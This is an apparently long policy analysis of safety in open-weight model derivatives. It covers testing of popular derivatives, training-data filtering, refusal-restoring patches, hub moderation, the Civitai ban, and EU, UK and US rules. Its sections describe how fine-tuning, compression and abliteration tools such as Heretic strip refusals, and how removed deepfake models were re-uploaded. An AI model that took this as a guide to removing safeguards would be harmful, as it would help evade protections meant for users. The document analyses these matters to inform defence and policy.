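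The workload could be quite small. Longpre and colleagues found 2,875 models in 265 weekly top-200 lists, so about ten models a week entered the list for the first time. Testing each one on entry with the audit's full set of prompts would require roughly 125,000 answers a week. The number may be higher now that more models appear, but the list also includes many models that don't generate text.

The laboratory would need to add up the downloads of all compressed copies of a derivative, because repackagers spread its users over many pages. A maker could still avoid a test by publishing the same model under twenty names, each below the threshold, unless the laboratory recognised them as near-copies. Triggers therefore can't replace the random sample, which gives such models a chance of selection in proportion to their use.

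A test result also applies only to the version tested. Mir2k uploaded its two models on 22 and 24 November but did not add the harmful template instructions until the 26th. People who downloaded the files earlier got the hidden program without the instructions to start it. A behaviour test on 25 November would have shown an ordinary uncensored model, though a check of the file's length would have revealed the hidden program on the first day. Any change to a repository, including its template, should therefore prompt at least a short new test.

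Predicting which derivatives will become popular would save even more time, but current methods aren't reliable enough. *Learning From the Best* trained a classifier on features such as the length of the model card and the number of files. Given one popular and one unpopular model, as measured by downloads, the classifier picked the popular one 86% of the time, but it did noticeably worse on types of models and makers that it hadn't trained on. The study also left out models less than 180 days old and those with fewer than two likes, so its results are weak evidence about newly published derivatives. Some makers may also have written a longer card because their model had become popular.

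Bhandari and colleagues forecast a model's growth from its early record, using an equation developed for citations of scientific papers. The equation describes an early rise that gradually levels off, and it fits most models reasonably well. But it failed for ten of the 50 models with the most fine-tunes, including several popular Llama models. It also handles sudden jumps badly, and those are what a safety tester most needs to anticipate. From 20 days of data, they predicted that DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. That is four times the total for all Qwen models from November 2023 to September 2025, so the forecast was almost certainly far too high.

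## At which point between developer and user do safety measures reach the most use?

A test can show that Larch-Med answers questions that Larch declined, but the copy on the nurse's laptop doesn't change until someone acts on the result. Several parties could have acted earlier. Larch's developer chose the training data, the clinic firm chose how to fine-tune the model, and the hobbyist chose how to compress it. A hub then offered the file for download, and an application loaded it on the laptop. If the nurse had used a website instead, a hosting company would have run the model on its own servers.

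What a measure achieves at any of these points depends on three proportions: the share of all use that passes through the point (r), the share of that use to which the measure actually applies (a), and the share of harmful answers it prevents where it applies (e). If harmful answers are spread evenly over use, then

share of harmful answers prevented = r × a × e

If only 1% of users switch on a safeguard that stops 90% of harmful answers, it prevents 0.9% of them overall. A safeguard that stops only 20% prevents 10% overall if it is built into copies that half of all users download. Multiplying effectiveness by reach in this way suits use-driven harm. Access-driven harm depends on whether the few people who intend harm can avoid the safeguard, and they have a reason to try.

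### Base developers

Safety measures that Larch's developer builds into the weights reach every derivative, including private ones that never appear on a hub. Since 52 base models account for 80% of all fine-tunes, a fairly small number of developers could affect most of the long tail. However, fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and abliteration can remove them. It is harder to add knowledge that the model lacks. If Larch's training data included nothing about a dangerous subject, a derivative that no longer refuses can still provide little information about it.

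O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea on biology that could help somebody make a weapon. They had a language model list technical terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. A program then searched the training data and passed any document with at least two of these terms to a small classifier, which decided whether to drop it. More than 90% of the documents never went to the classifier, so it used less than 1% of the computation that training took. A stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, or about 8% of the pre-training data.

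The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, one on all the data and others on filtered data. They measured dangerous knowledge indirectly, with questions on related but harmless biology, and left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. When the models had to judge each possible answer on its own, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall noticeably.

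The team then tried to put the knowledge back. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much training as safeguards added after pre-training could withstand. Each attempt lasted about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so the result doesn't show what a well-funded laboratory could do.

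A second test is closer to the clinic firm's situation. The filtered models gained no knowledge of the subject from further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, but the same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard added to another model after pre-training. Larch-Med would therefore probably still lack the knowledge missing from Larch, even if it lost Larch's refusals.

Filtering works only for harms that depend on knowledge of a subject the developer can describe and ordinary users don't need. Larch-Med needs information about lethal doses, and encouraging self-harm takes no special knowledge. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that a user supplies in the prompt or that a search tool finds. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone with such a search tool could use it without the model, so the model may add little. Their models were small and had no chat training,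 and factual knowledge is only part of what helping with a weapon requires.

Filtering by one developer does little against somebody who can pick a different model family. To be effective, filtering would have to cover all the most capable open models, and it can't change those that people have already downloaded. Several leading developers had mentioned filtering by the time of the study, but none had said precisely what they removed or how well it had worked.

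Developers can also try to make refusals survive later changes to the weights, but *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that such defences are still weak.

A licence that restricts how people may use a model also applies, in principle, to every copy. Lin and colleagues examined 188 web applications and traced the models behind them where they could. At least a quarter of the uncensored open models they found were being used in breach of their licences.

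### Makers of derivatives and repackagers

The clinic firm is the first party that could notice that Larch-Med fails to refuse harmful requests, and it would probably want to know. But there are hundreds of thousands of derivatives, so a measure that relies on each maker's effort would reach few of them. Changing the tools that makers share would reach many more. For example, a fine-tuning program could test the model on a hundred harmful requests before and after training and report the change in how many it refuses. This test would miss a drop of two or three percentage points but catch a serious one.

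Repackagers can prevent some losses by choosing a different format. In Kadadekar's tests, AWQ and GPTQ weakened refusals far more than GGUF with five or more bits per weight. An account that compresses thousands of models could also test each of its recipes on several of them and drop the recipes that do damage.

Written warnings have less reach because model cards tend to lose detail from parent to derivative. A warning the clinic firm wrote might never reach the nurse.

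Han and Takahashi, whose audit covered twenty published models, wanted a repair that works without retraining. Their patch, published in November 2026, is abliteration in reverse. As in abliteration, they compare the original chat model's internal states on harmful and harmless prompts, here to find a direction v for each layer. They then change the derivative's weight matrices W in that layer:

W′ = W + λ v vᵀW

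Abliteration subtracts the part of W's output along this direction, while the patch slightly amplifies it. Themultiplier λ sets the patch's strength, and was 0.2 for the small models and 0.4 for the larger ones. Finding the directions for a small model takes one or two minutes on a single graphics processor. The patch is a small adapter, and the same one fits every derivative of the same original model.

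The table shows how the scores changed, in percentage points. A negative number for excessive refusal means that the models refused more harmless requests.

| Derivatives of | Safety | Cyber | Excessive refusal | General ability | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (8 models) | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (4) | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (4) | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
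| Qwen3.5-27B (4) | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

The Llama-3.2-1B group had lost 4.9 points of safety on average, so a gain of 8.5 left it safer than the original. But on the average of the four scores, the patch recovered only 2.3 of the 4.2 points the group had lost, and three of the eight models ended up with a lower average than before. The patch also raised the safety score of the Qwen3-1.7B group, which hadn't lost any safety on average. It therefore seems to make models more cautious in general rather than specifically restore what they lost in fine-tuning.

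The side effects are worst in the largest models, which are also the most useful. A patched Qwen3.5-27B derivative refuses more harmless requests and is slightly less capable, which gives its users a reason to remove the patch. The choice of harmless prompts used to build the patch may partly explain this. When Han and Takahashi used everyday instructions instead of prompts that merely sound dangerous, two of the derivatives that had refused more harmless requests with the original patch refused fewer than they had with no patch.

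Some of the measured gain may not be real. In a few cases, the judges changed their verdict from compliance to refusal even though the model's answer began almost identically. The prompts used to build the patch also came from the same benchmarks as the test prompts, so the patch may work less well on other requests.

Other patches involve similar trade-offs. Han and Takahashi tried two earlier methods on the same eight Llama models. SafetyLock raised safety by 5.8 points, but the models refused so many more harmless requests that their average score fell. RESTA raised safety by 5.9 points, made the models slightly more willing to answer harmless requests, and matched the new patch's average score. RESTA may be the better choice for a product for the general public.

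Wang and colleagues' SafeGene adapter lowered the rate of harmful answers by 11.5 points on average, after fine-tuning had raised it by 7.7, and hardly changed accuracy on the models' own tasks. The reduction ranged from about 21 points for derivatives of Qwen2.5-1.5B to about four for those of Llama-3-8B. The researchers extract the adapter once per model family by comparing a safe model with a copy they have deliberately made less safe, but each new derivative still needs a few examples and a short adjustment. The clinic firm could manage that for one model, but a repackager with thousands would have to automate it.

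All these patches share the problem that somebody has to choose to attach them. On the eight Llama models, Han and Takahashi's patch reduced harmful answers in the safety tests from about 49% to 41%, so e is about 0.17. If 2% of use were on patched models, the patch would prevent about 0.3% of harmful answers. Now suppose that lmstudio-community, which had 16.4% of downloads of recent models, built equally good patches into every copy it published. That would prevent about 2.8%, and the nurse wouldn't have to do anything. (Nobody seems to have tested whether the gain survives compression.)

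People who chose a model because it doesn't refuse would not attach a patch. Even when Han and Takahashi attached one to larger uncensored models, it tended to change them less than it changed other models. Publishing a patch also carries some risk, because people can use the same directions to weaken refusals. Han and Takahashi plan to release theirs in stages, with a review for misuse. The added risk is probably small, because tools such as Heretic already find refusal directions automatically.

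### Model hubs

A hub can act on a model even if its maker doesn't want to fix it. According to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), Hugging Face has more than 18 million users, and over 200,000 companies use it. Most public derivatives pass through it, even if people later get them from Ollama or another site.

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker points out that a model with its safeguards removed wasn't necessarily designed for any of these purposes. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. Another abliterated version of GLM-5.3 from the same account stayed on the site. Users can download it once they accept certain conditions, and its maker claims it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other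 accounts continued to advertise models for cyberattacks. Hugging Face did not respond when asked why it had removed only one.

These models are easy to find, since a search for "abliterated" returns thousands within seconds. The hard part is deciding which of them to forbid. Andrew Arditi, whose research led to abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about such models. A rule based on a model's intended purpose is also easy to avoid, because a maker can delete "offensive cyber" from the page and upload the same weights. Such a rule would still make the model harder for beginners to find, but also for anyone searching for dangerous models to test.

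Hugging Face relies heavily on its users to report problems. Its documentation page *Moderation* explains that a report on a repository opens a public discussion, in which the user gives a reason such as an ethical or legal issue. Lin and colleagues say the company acts on uncensored models only after such reports. Relying on reports probably works best for popular models that offend somebody. The nurse is unlikely to report Larch-Med for failing to refuse a request, and people who searched for an uncensored model have no reason to report it for being uncensored.

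Hubs also have milder options than removal:

- Hugging Face's terms allow it to "unrank" content, which makes it harder to find without deleting it. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, found similar provisions at 270 of 343 platforms. Unranking would mainly affect people who browse, since anyone with a direct link could still download the model.
- The hub can put a notice in front of a model. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Model Card Guidelines*, its "Not-For-All-Audiences" tag works this way, but users can simply click through it.
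- The hub can protect its rankings. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* quotes a ban on offering rewards for likes, which makes it a little harder to push an unsafe derivative up the list.
- The hub can show test results. Hugging Face already works with the company Protect AI to scan models for malicious code, and users can see the results before they download, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

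Refusal test results could appear in the same place. The clinic firm would learn that Larch-Med had lost refusals, and so would any clinic about to download it. This would help more people who don't know that anything is missing than any other step a hub can take. But a public score would also show which models refuse least, and some people would use it to find those models. A hub could reduce this problem by sending the exact results to the maker and showing everyone else only whether an ordinary derivative had passed. Makers of uncensored models already advertise their refusal rates, so a failed mark would tell their users little new.

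Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, promised that the hub would stay open to models from every developer. He also said Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation, among other things, but gave no details. Nvidia makes chips that people use to run open models and has published more than 500 models on the site, so it gains when people download more of them. But it can afford far more testing than Hugging Face could alone, and a scandal over a dangerous model would now damage a much larger company.

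### What happened when Civitai removed models

The largest known removal of derivatives took place on Civitai, the hub for image models. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) examined 221,304 items on the site and found that 33,804, or 15%, were adapters made to depict real people. Civitai's rules allowed many of these models at the time, although people could ask the site to remove their likeness. The site did act against models optimised for sexual images of children. It had blocked 400 attempts to upload them, as Hawkins and colleagues report, and was removing roughly five to ten models a month.

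In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people, and at least 50,000 models disappeared from the site. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that the pressure came from payment processors, which did not want to be associated with such material. Because they could threaten the whole site's income, they achieved in a few weeks what years of complaints had not. But companies that want to avoid embarrassment have little reason to distinguish carefully between models. The deleted models included two of Vladimir Putin, which someone might have wanted for satire.

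In the short time Civitai gave uploaders before it deleted the models, some users organised an archive and wrote software that copied models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the deleted models there, about a tenth of the total. Hawkins and colleagues had earlier found only 197 deepfake models on Hugging Face, so Civitai's ban seems to have increased the number there at least 25-fold.

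No one appears to have published download figures from before and after the ban, so its effect on use is unknown. In earlier figures, which allow only a rough estimate, downloads of Civitai's "Celebrity" models fell slowly with popularity rank, following a power law with an exponent of about 0.6. If the 50,000 deleted models followed the same pattern, a random tenth of them would have had about 10% of the downloads, and the most popular tenth about 40%. The copies on Hugging Face therefore probably cover between 10% and 40% of what people used to download. This estimate excludes copies in private collections and on other sites.

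Actual use of the copies is probably even lower, because they are now hard to find. The archivists gave them generic names, so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name doesn't bring them up, and only an index on another website shows whom each one depicts. A man who wants fake pictures of an actress and searches once will probably fail, but a member of the archive group will still find the copies. This fits the view that removal stops many casual users but few determined ones, although nobody has counted either group.

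Hugging Face could have stopped many of the re-uploads by checking new files against a list of the deleted models' digital fingerprints. Civitai identifies each file by such a fingerprint, and Wagner and Cetinic had a list of them for the deleted models. This check would catch exact copies with little effort, though uploaders could respond by altering the files. The hubs would have to share such lists, and the second hub would have to be willing to remove the models. Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions about whether it planned to moderate them.

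The hub's rules on this point aren't clear, even to people who have studied them. Hawkins and colleagues quote a ban on content published without the explicit consent of the people it depicts, and conclude that the deepfake models they found there probably broke it. 404 Media found no explicit ban on models of real people, only one on sexual content made without consent. Under 404 Media's reading, the rules are broken only when somebody uses a model to make a sexual image without consent, which usually happens on a private computer where the hub can't see it.

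Similar tools were still easy to find on Hugging Face a year later. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes tests by the watchdog AI Forensics in which seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman when plainly asked to. Only 3% of tools had any moderation, a figure that must come from a larger group than those nine.

Removing an uncensored text model from one hub is likely to achieve less than removing a deepfake model. Many uncensored models are already on other platforms, and a new one takes minutes to make. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the program Heretic, is preparing to keep it available if hubs start removing abliterated models, according to Michigan Public. A deepfake model is also quick to make, but only for somebody who has photographs of the person.

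### Programs that run models, and hosting services

A model on a user's own computer needs a program such as Ollama or LM Studio to run it. A few such programs handle a great deal of local use, including the use of derivatives that people got from mirror sites or friends. The programs' developers can choose which models to recommend, warn users about a derivative that has failed a test, or add a standing instruction to refuse dangerous requests.

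Defaults matter most, because many people never change them. If Ollama had offered a safer default in place of the Dolphin models, the change could have affected nearly 500 of the GitHub projects that use or recommend an uncensored model. Some developers would have looked for another uncensored model, but others probably took the one that was easiest to install.

A program could also attach a family's safety patch whenever it loads an ordinary derivative, unless the user switches the patch off. If such a program handled a third of all use and 90% of users left the patch on, it would prevent about 5% of harmful answers at the effectiveness measured on the small Llama models (0.33 × 0.9 × 0.17). That is nearly twice the effect of building patches into all of lmstudio-community's copies. But the program would have to identify each derivative's family correctly, and with larger models the extra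 refusals would annoy many users. No one seems to have tried this, or measured how well warnings work.

These programs are poor places to watch for misuse. A developer could build monitoring into one, but the monitoring could expose the nurse's private questions about patients, and people with something to hide would choose a program without it.

Only a company that runs the model on its own servers can monitor and filter its use, and these protections work even if the derivative no longer refuses any request. Hosting also makes it more practical to filter dangerous knowledge out of training data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a host could run a model without this knowledge and give only trusted customers access to a database that supplies it. A trusted vaccine researcher, for example, could then get fuller answers than other users.

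Hosts rarely publish the number of requests for each derivative, so the share of use that goes through them is unknown. Some hosts also don't want to prevent misuse. Of the 543 models that Lin and colleagues traced behind web applications, 173 were uncensored, and some services charge for access to uncensored models. Muah.AI, for example, charges many of its users $19.99 a month. But a business that takes monthly payments depends on payment processors, as Civitai did, so outsiders can put pressure on it through those processors, which they can't do with a free file on a laptop.

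Stricter hosts would also push some customers towards local models. This may not matter much to someone who only wants erotic fiction, but someone planning a fraud would lose convenience and perhaps access to the largest models, which won't run on a home computer. Hosting is therefore one of the few places where a measure can slow down people who intend harm without affecting everyone else.

### Which measures reach whom

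| Measure | Ordinary users of a degraded derivative | People who mean harm |
|---|---|---|
| Base developer filters the training data | Reaches all later derivatives, but only for the chosen subjects | Reaches them too, unless another capable family has the same knowledge |
| Maker tests before publishing | Prevents accidental losses, one derivative at a time | No effect |
| Repackager checks its recipes or builds in a patch | Reaches many people, who need do nothing | They choose another copy |
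| Hub shows test results | Reaches most people who download from it | Little effect, and exact scores could help them |
| Hub removes or unranks models | Little effect, since these derivatives break no rule | Stops some casual users; determined ones find copies |
| Local program changes its defaults | Reaches many people, including those who got the file elsewhere | Affects only those who take what is offered |
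| Hosting service monitors and filters | Reaches all its customers | Reaches those who need the service |

The best points for addressing accidental losses of safety are the repackagers and the programs that run models, because relatively few organisations control them and their users mostly accept what they are given. The hub is the natural place to publish test results. Even with generous assumptions, patches would prevent only a few percent of harmful answers, so improving the patches would help at least as much as distributing them more widely.

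Skilled people who want to cause serious harm can avoid every safety measure applied after release, except limits on hosted models too large to run on their own machines. For these people, the developer's decisions before release about what to leave out of the training data and whether to publish the weights matter most.

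## Which derivatives do current laws reach, and would rules based on use work better?

Repackagers, hubs and hosting companies mostly decide for themselves whether to take safety measures. A law could require them to, but lawmakers would first have to choose which of several million models to cover. Coverage under existing laws depends mostly on the computing power used to build a model or the purpose its maker intended, and only slightly on how many people use it.

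### The European Union's compute line

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model is whoever develops a model that can do many tasks and puts it on the European market under their own name. The provider must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act classes the most advanced models as having systemic risk, and their providers must also test them for dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can impose fines from 2 August 2026, but providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

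The Act classifies models mainly by training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. As a guide, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk.

The Act doesn't specify when a person who alters a model becomes the provider of the result, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. Modifiers become providers only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, a change is significant if it uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If modifiers can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP when the original has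 systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP when it doesn't.

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at 6 × weights × tokens. Suppose Larch's developer trained its eight billion weights on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

A third of this is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The clinic firm trained Larch-Med on 20,000 examples. If each example had 500 tokens and the firm went through them three times, it trained on 30 million tokens, which used 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

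| Change to Larch | Compute in FLOP | How far below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on 100 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 50 times |
| Larch-Med | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | about 170,000 times |
| The same kind of training on only 100 examples | 7.2 × 10¹⁵ | about 33 million times |
| Abliteration with 1,000 prompts of 50 tokens | 8 × 10¹⁴ | about 300 million times |

(Abliteration only runs the model, which takes about a third as much compute per token as training it.)

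The clinic firm would need five trillion tokens of training data to cross the threshold. Larch-Med's training would use about 23,000 times too little compute even under the fixed threshold for modifiers who don't know Larch's compute. Downloads don't count, so ten million users would make no difference. Compute is also a poor measure of how much safety a model has lost, since Hsiung and colleagues needed only 100 harmless examples to undo most of a model's safety training.

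The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet its criterion, and expects more to do so as people use more compute to modify models. It set a high threshold to exempt the many people who make small changes. One of its reasons for the threshold is that a base developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will affect systemic risk. This suggests that the base developer should anticipate smaller changes, including abliteration, but only providers of systemic-risk models have to assess systemic risk.

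The one-third compute threshold is a guide, however, and the guidelines don't bind the courts. Abliterating a very capable model takes almost no compute but may well change its systemic risk significantly. A court could decide that someone who does this is a provider, although the Commission's FAQ presents the one-third rule as decisive.

Crossing the line would do little to help the nurse. A modifier has to document only the modification, and providers of freely licensed open models without systemic risk are exempt from this duty. They must still have a copyright policy and summarise their training data, but nobody has to check whether the model refuses dangerous requests. The rules might not apply to a hobbyist at all, because the Act covers only models supplied as part of a commercial activity, though this can include models supplied for free.

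The Act's separate rules for AI systems with high-risk uses do depend on purpose. If the clinic firm sold Larch-Med as part of a medical device, it could face strict requirements however little compute it had used. But the EU has postponed the requirements for such products to August 2028, and they would apply to the product rather than to a file that a nurse downloads from a hub.

### User numbers in the EU rules

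The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk if it concludes, using criteria in an annex to the Act, that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Two of the criteria concern use. One is the number of registered end-users, and the other is impact on the EU market, which is presumed to be high once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. According to a recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, future thresholds could also take account of how many people a model may affect.

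These criteria suit a chatbot with customer accounts better than a file on a laptop. The nurse isn't a registered user of Larch-Med. If registration with a hub counted, every model on a large hub might be "available" to 10,000 businesses, including models that nobody had downloaded. Designation also imposes duties on a model's provider, and under the guidelines the clinic firm isn't a provider.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left these thresholds and criteria unchanged. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note in which the Commission planned to review the compute threshold in 2026 but gave low priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months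 and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold.

### Rules based on purpose

The July amendments, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added a rule that applies regardless of compute or popularity. From 2 December 2026, it bans supplying or using AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban on supply applies if the system is intended to produce such material, or if it lacks reasonable safeguards and such material is a foreseeable and repeatable result that takes no significant technical modification.

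The second case could matter a lot for open image generators. The European Union lists cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse among the possible safeguards. It also accepts that how a developer releases a model, for example as open source, affects which corrections are reasonable afterwards. It is unclear whether adding someone else's adapter to a generator is a "significant technical modification". Loading an adapter may take only a few clicks, although making one takes some work. It is also unclear whether an adapter counts as an AI system on its own.

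The UK has taken a similar approach through criminal law. One section of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, criminalises making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing for creating such images. Another, *Purported intimate image generators*, covers making, adapting or supplying tools for producing fake intimate images. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), but in late August the official text still marked the child sexual abuse offence as not yet in force.

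A purpose rule suits harms in the long tail. Civitai's "Celebrity" models outside the top 100 had about 390 downloads each, so almost any threshold based on use would miss them. Under a purpose rule, a prosecutor needs only one model and evidence of what it was for. But that evidence can be hard to get if the maker gives the model a neutral name, and the maker of a general "uncensored" model can truthfully say that it has many lawful uses. A purpose rule also can't reach Larch-Med, because nobody made it to harm people.

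### The United States

In 2024 the US Commerce Department found no need to restrict open models for the time being, Fortune (2024) reported. But it recommended that the government prepare to monitor them and act if they became more dangerous, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up government reviews of advanced models before release. The reviews are voluntary, and a draft gave two government agencies up to 30 days for each one, according to SmarterX. Open-weight models are exempt, but Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* in August that officials were considering whether to include them. The White House doesn't plan to publish the framework (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*), so outsiders can't examine how it selects models.

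The public argument was mostly about China. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) notes that the framework relies on cooperation from developers, which is of little use against laboratories in a rival country. According to a New York Times report summarised by The Decoder, officials considered sanctioning Chinese makers of open models, putting them on a trade blacklist, and banning American cloud companies from doing business with them, but backed off after objections from Silicon Valley. In September, Mozilla wrote that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. The government may still return to the idea, since in July an official pointed to further work on Chinese open models, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026).

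Opponents of restrictions argue that open models spread the benefits of AI and make users less dependent on a few suppliers. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) compares open models to open-source software, which generations of American engineers have used to build companies. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, denied that his company had ever advocated banning open models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He would rather keep powerful chips away from authoritarian governments.

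Selecting models by country of origin would be a poor way to find degraded derivatives. A ban on Qwen would cover more than 170,000 derivatives, many of them harmless, but would not cover any "uncensored" version of Llama or Gemma. Restrictions on cloud companies might limit access to the largest Chinese models, which few people can run at home, but the small ones already on people's laptops would keep working.

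### What if duties began at a certain level of use?

Suppose a law required a safety test for every derivative with more than 100,000 downloads. The stricter count by Longpre and colleagues found 2.2 billion downloads over five years, so at most 22,000 models could have that many. The real number must be much smaller, and many of these models don't generate text. Such a law would be manageable, and unlike the compute and purpose rules, it would reach a popular Larch-Med that had lost its refusals by accident.

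But the threshold can't be very low, because by the same arithmetic up to 2.2 million models could reach 1,000 downloads. A high threshold, though, would miss much of the large middle group of models, which has 48% of downloads. It would also take effect only after many people had copied the model, and a warning might never reach them.

A rule based on use would require someone to measure that use. The clinic firm can't see who runs Larch-Med at home. A hub can count downloads, which are a flawed measure of use, and a hosting company can count requests. Developers of local programs could count conversations, but only by collecting data from people who may have chosen a local model for privacy. A legal threshold would need to define a single unit of use and require access to the logs.

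Makers could avoid the duty, just as they could avoid a laboratory's test, by splitting a model's users across several copies. A regulator could add up the users of all near-identical copies, but a maker could then alter each copy slightly. Counting users across the whole family would prevent this, but it would make Larch's developer responsible for thousands of models made by strangers.

Fake downloads are a bigger problem for a law than for a testing programme, because a rival could use a simple script to trigger legal duties for a volunteer.

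Running the tests may not cost much for a small model, but a volunteer whose model became popular would also have to understand the law, interpret the results and perhaps repair the model. Some would delete their work as it approached the threshold, or publish anonymously. Deletion wouldn't remove copies that people already had, and it might leave them with nobody to fix a fault. A lighter duty would avoid some of these problems. The hub could run the test, and the maker would only have to respond to a bad result. If the maker didn't respond, the hub would add a warning.

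Base developers could try to impose a similar rule through their licences, but EU law discourages this. The European Commission doesn't treat a licence as open source if it restricts use above a certain number of users, so the developer could lose its exemption from the documentation duties. But the Commission allows proportionate safety terms, and a requirement to test popular derivatives might qualify.

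A threshold based on use would also miss most access-driven harm. An unguarded version of a very capable model could help an attacker on the day it was released, before it had a hundred downloads. The threshold would also miss private fine-tunes such as Cursor's, unless the law counted users of hosted services as well.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that regulators decide who may obtain the most capable models. A regulator would assess each system's capability, autonomy, field of use, declared purpose and safety record, then apply the strictest tier that any of these indicated. Nobody could download a model in the top tier, so outsiders couldn't make derivatives of it without safeguards. This addresses the problem that popularity rules miss, but it limits open release outright. Developers in countries without such a rule could still publish their weights.

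### Hubs or hosting services?

Under the EU guidelines, the person who uploads a model, not the hub, is its provider. Enforcing a rule against uploaders would mean finding hundreds of thousands of people, some of them anonymous. There are only a few large hubs, and they already hold the files and download logs. They could group near-identical copies, test a model when it crosses the threshold and show people the result before they download the model. But a hub can't tell how anyone uses the file afterwards, and strict duties might drive makers to other hubs, as Civitai's ban did.

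Hosting companies have more control, since they can monitor use and withdraw a faulty derivative from all their customers at once. In the EU, a company that builds Larch-Med into an online service may also be the provider of an AI system, with its own duties. Neither these controls nor these duties apply to the copy on the nurse's laptop.

Lawmakers could therefore require hubs to test popular derivatives and report the results, mainly to protect unsuspecting users. They could also require hosts to monitor use and prevent misuse.

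### How a weak rule can lower safety

A rule for one party also affects what the others do. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with a mathematical model of a base developer and a company that adapts its product. The developer moves first and brings safety to a level a. The adapter then raises it to b, or leaves it at a. The finished product earns r for each unit of safety. The developer receives a share δ of this revenue and the adapter gets the rest:

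developer's profit = δ·r·b − c₀·a²

adapter's profit = (1 − δ)·r·b − c₁·(b − a)²

The constants c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each party. Each party's cost grows with the square of the improvement it makes, so doubling the improvement quadruples the cost. Each party maximises its own profit, and if either withdraws, both get nothing. A regulator can set a minimum for a, for b or for both.

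If r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the parties share revenue equally, the results are:

| Rule | Developer's level a | Final level b | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Adapter must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Adapter must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Adapter must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and adapter 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

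A minimum of 0.38 lowers the product's safety from the 0.50 it would have reached without any rule. The developer knows that the adapter must reach 0.38 whatever happens, so it can spend nothing on safety and still collect half the revenue. This is slightly more profitable than contributing 0.25. The adapter then has to provide all the safety itself, and it stops at the legal minimum.

Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both parties receive some of the revenue, a safety minimum that applies only to the adapter can make the product less safe. For any such split, this happens at some minimum below the level of safety the product would have reached without the rule. In a simulation with three adapters, where the parties also invested in performance, a minimum for adapters alone made two of the three products less safe.

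A strict minimum for the adapter alone raises safety, but in the example it eliminates the adapter's profit. Minimums for both parties achieve the same safety and leave both better off than with no rule. The parties couldn't reach this outcome through a promise alone. Once the developer had built safety to 0.5, the adapter would earn 0.31 by stopping at 0.75, compared with 0.25 for going on to 1. The developer would expect this and contribute less. A law can enforce both minimums, and the researchers prove that, however the two parties share revenue, some pair of minimums benefits both.

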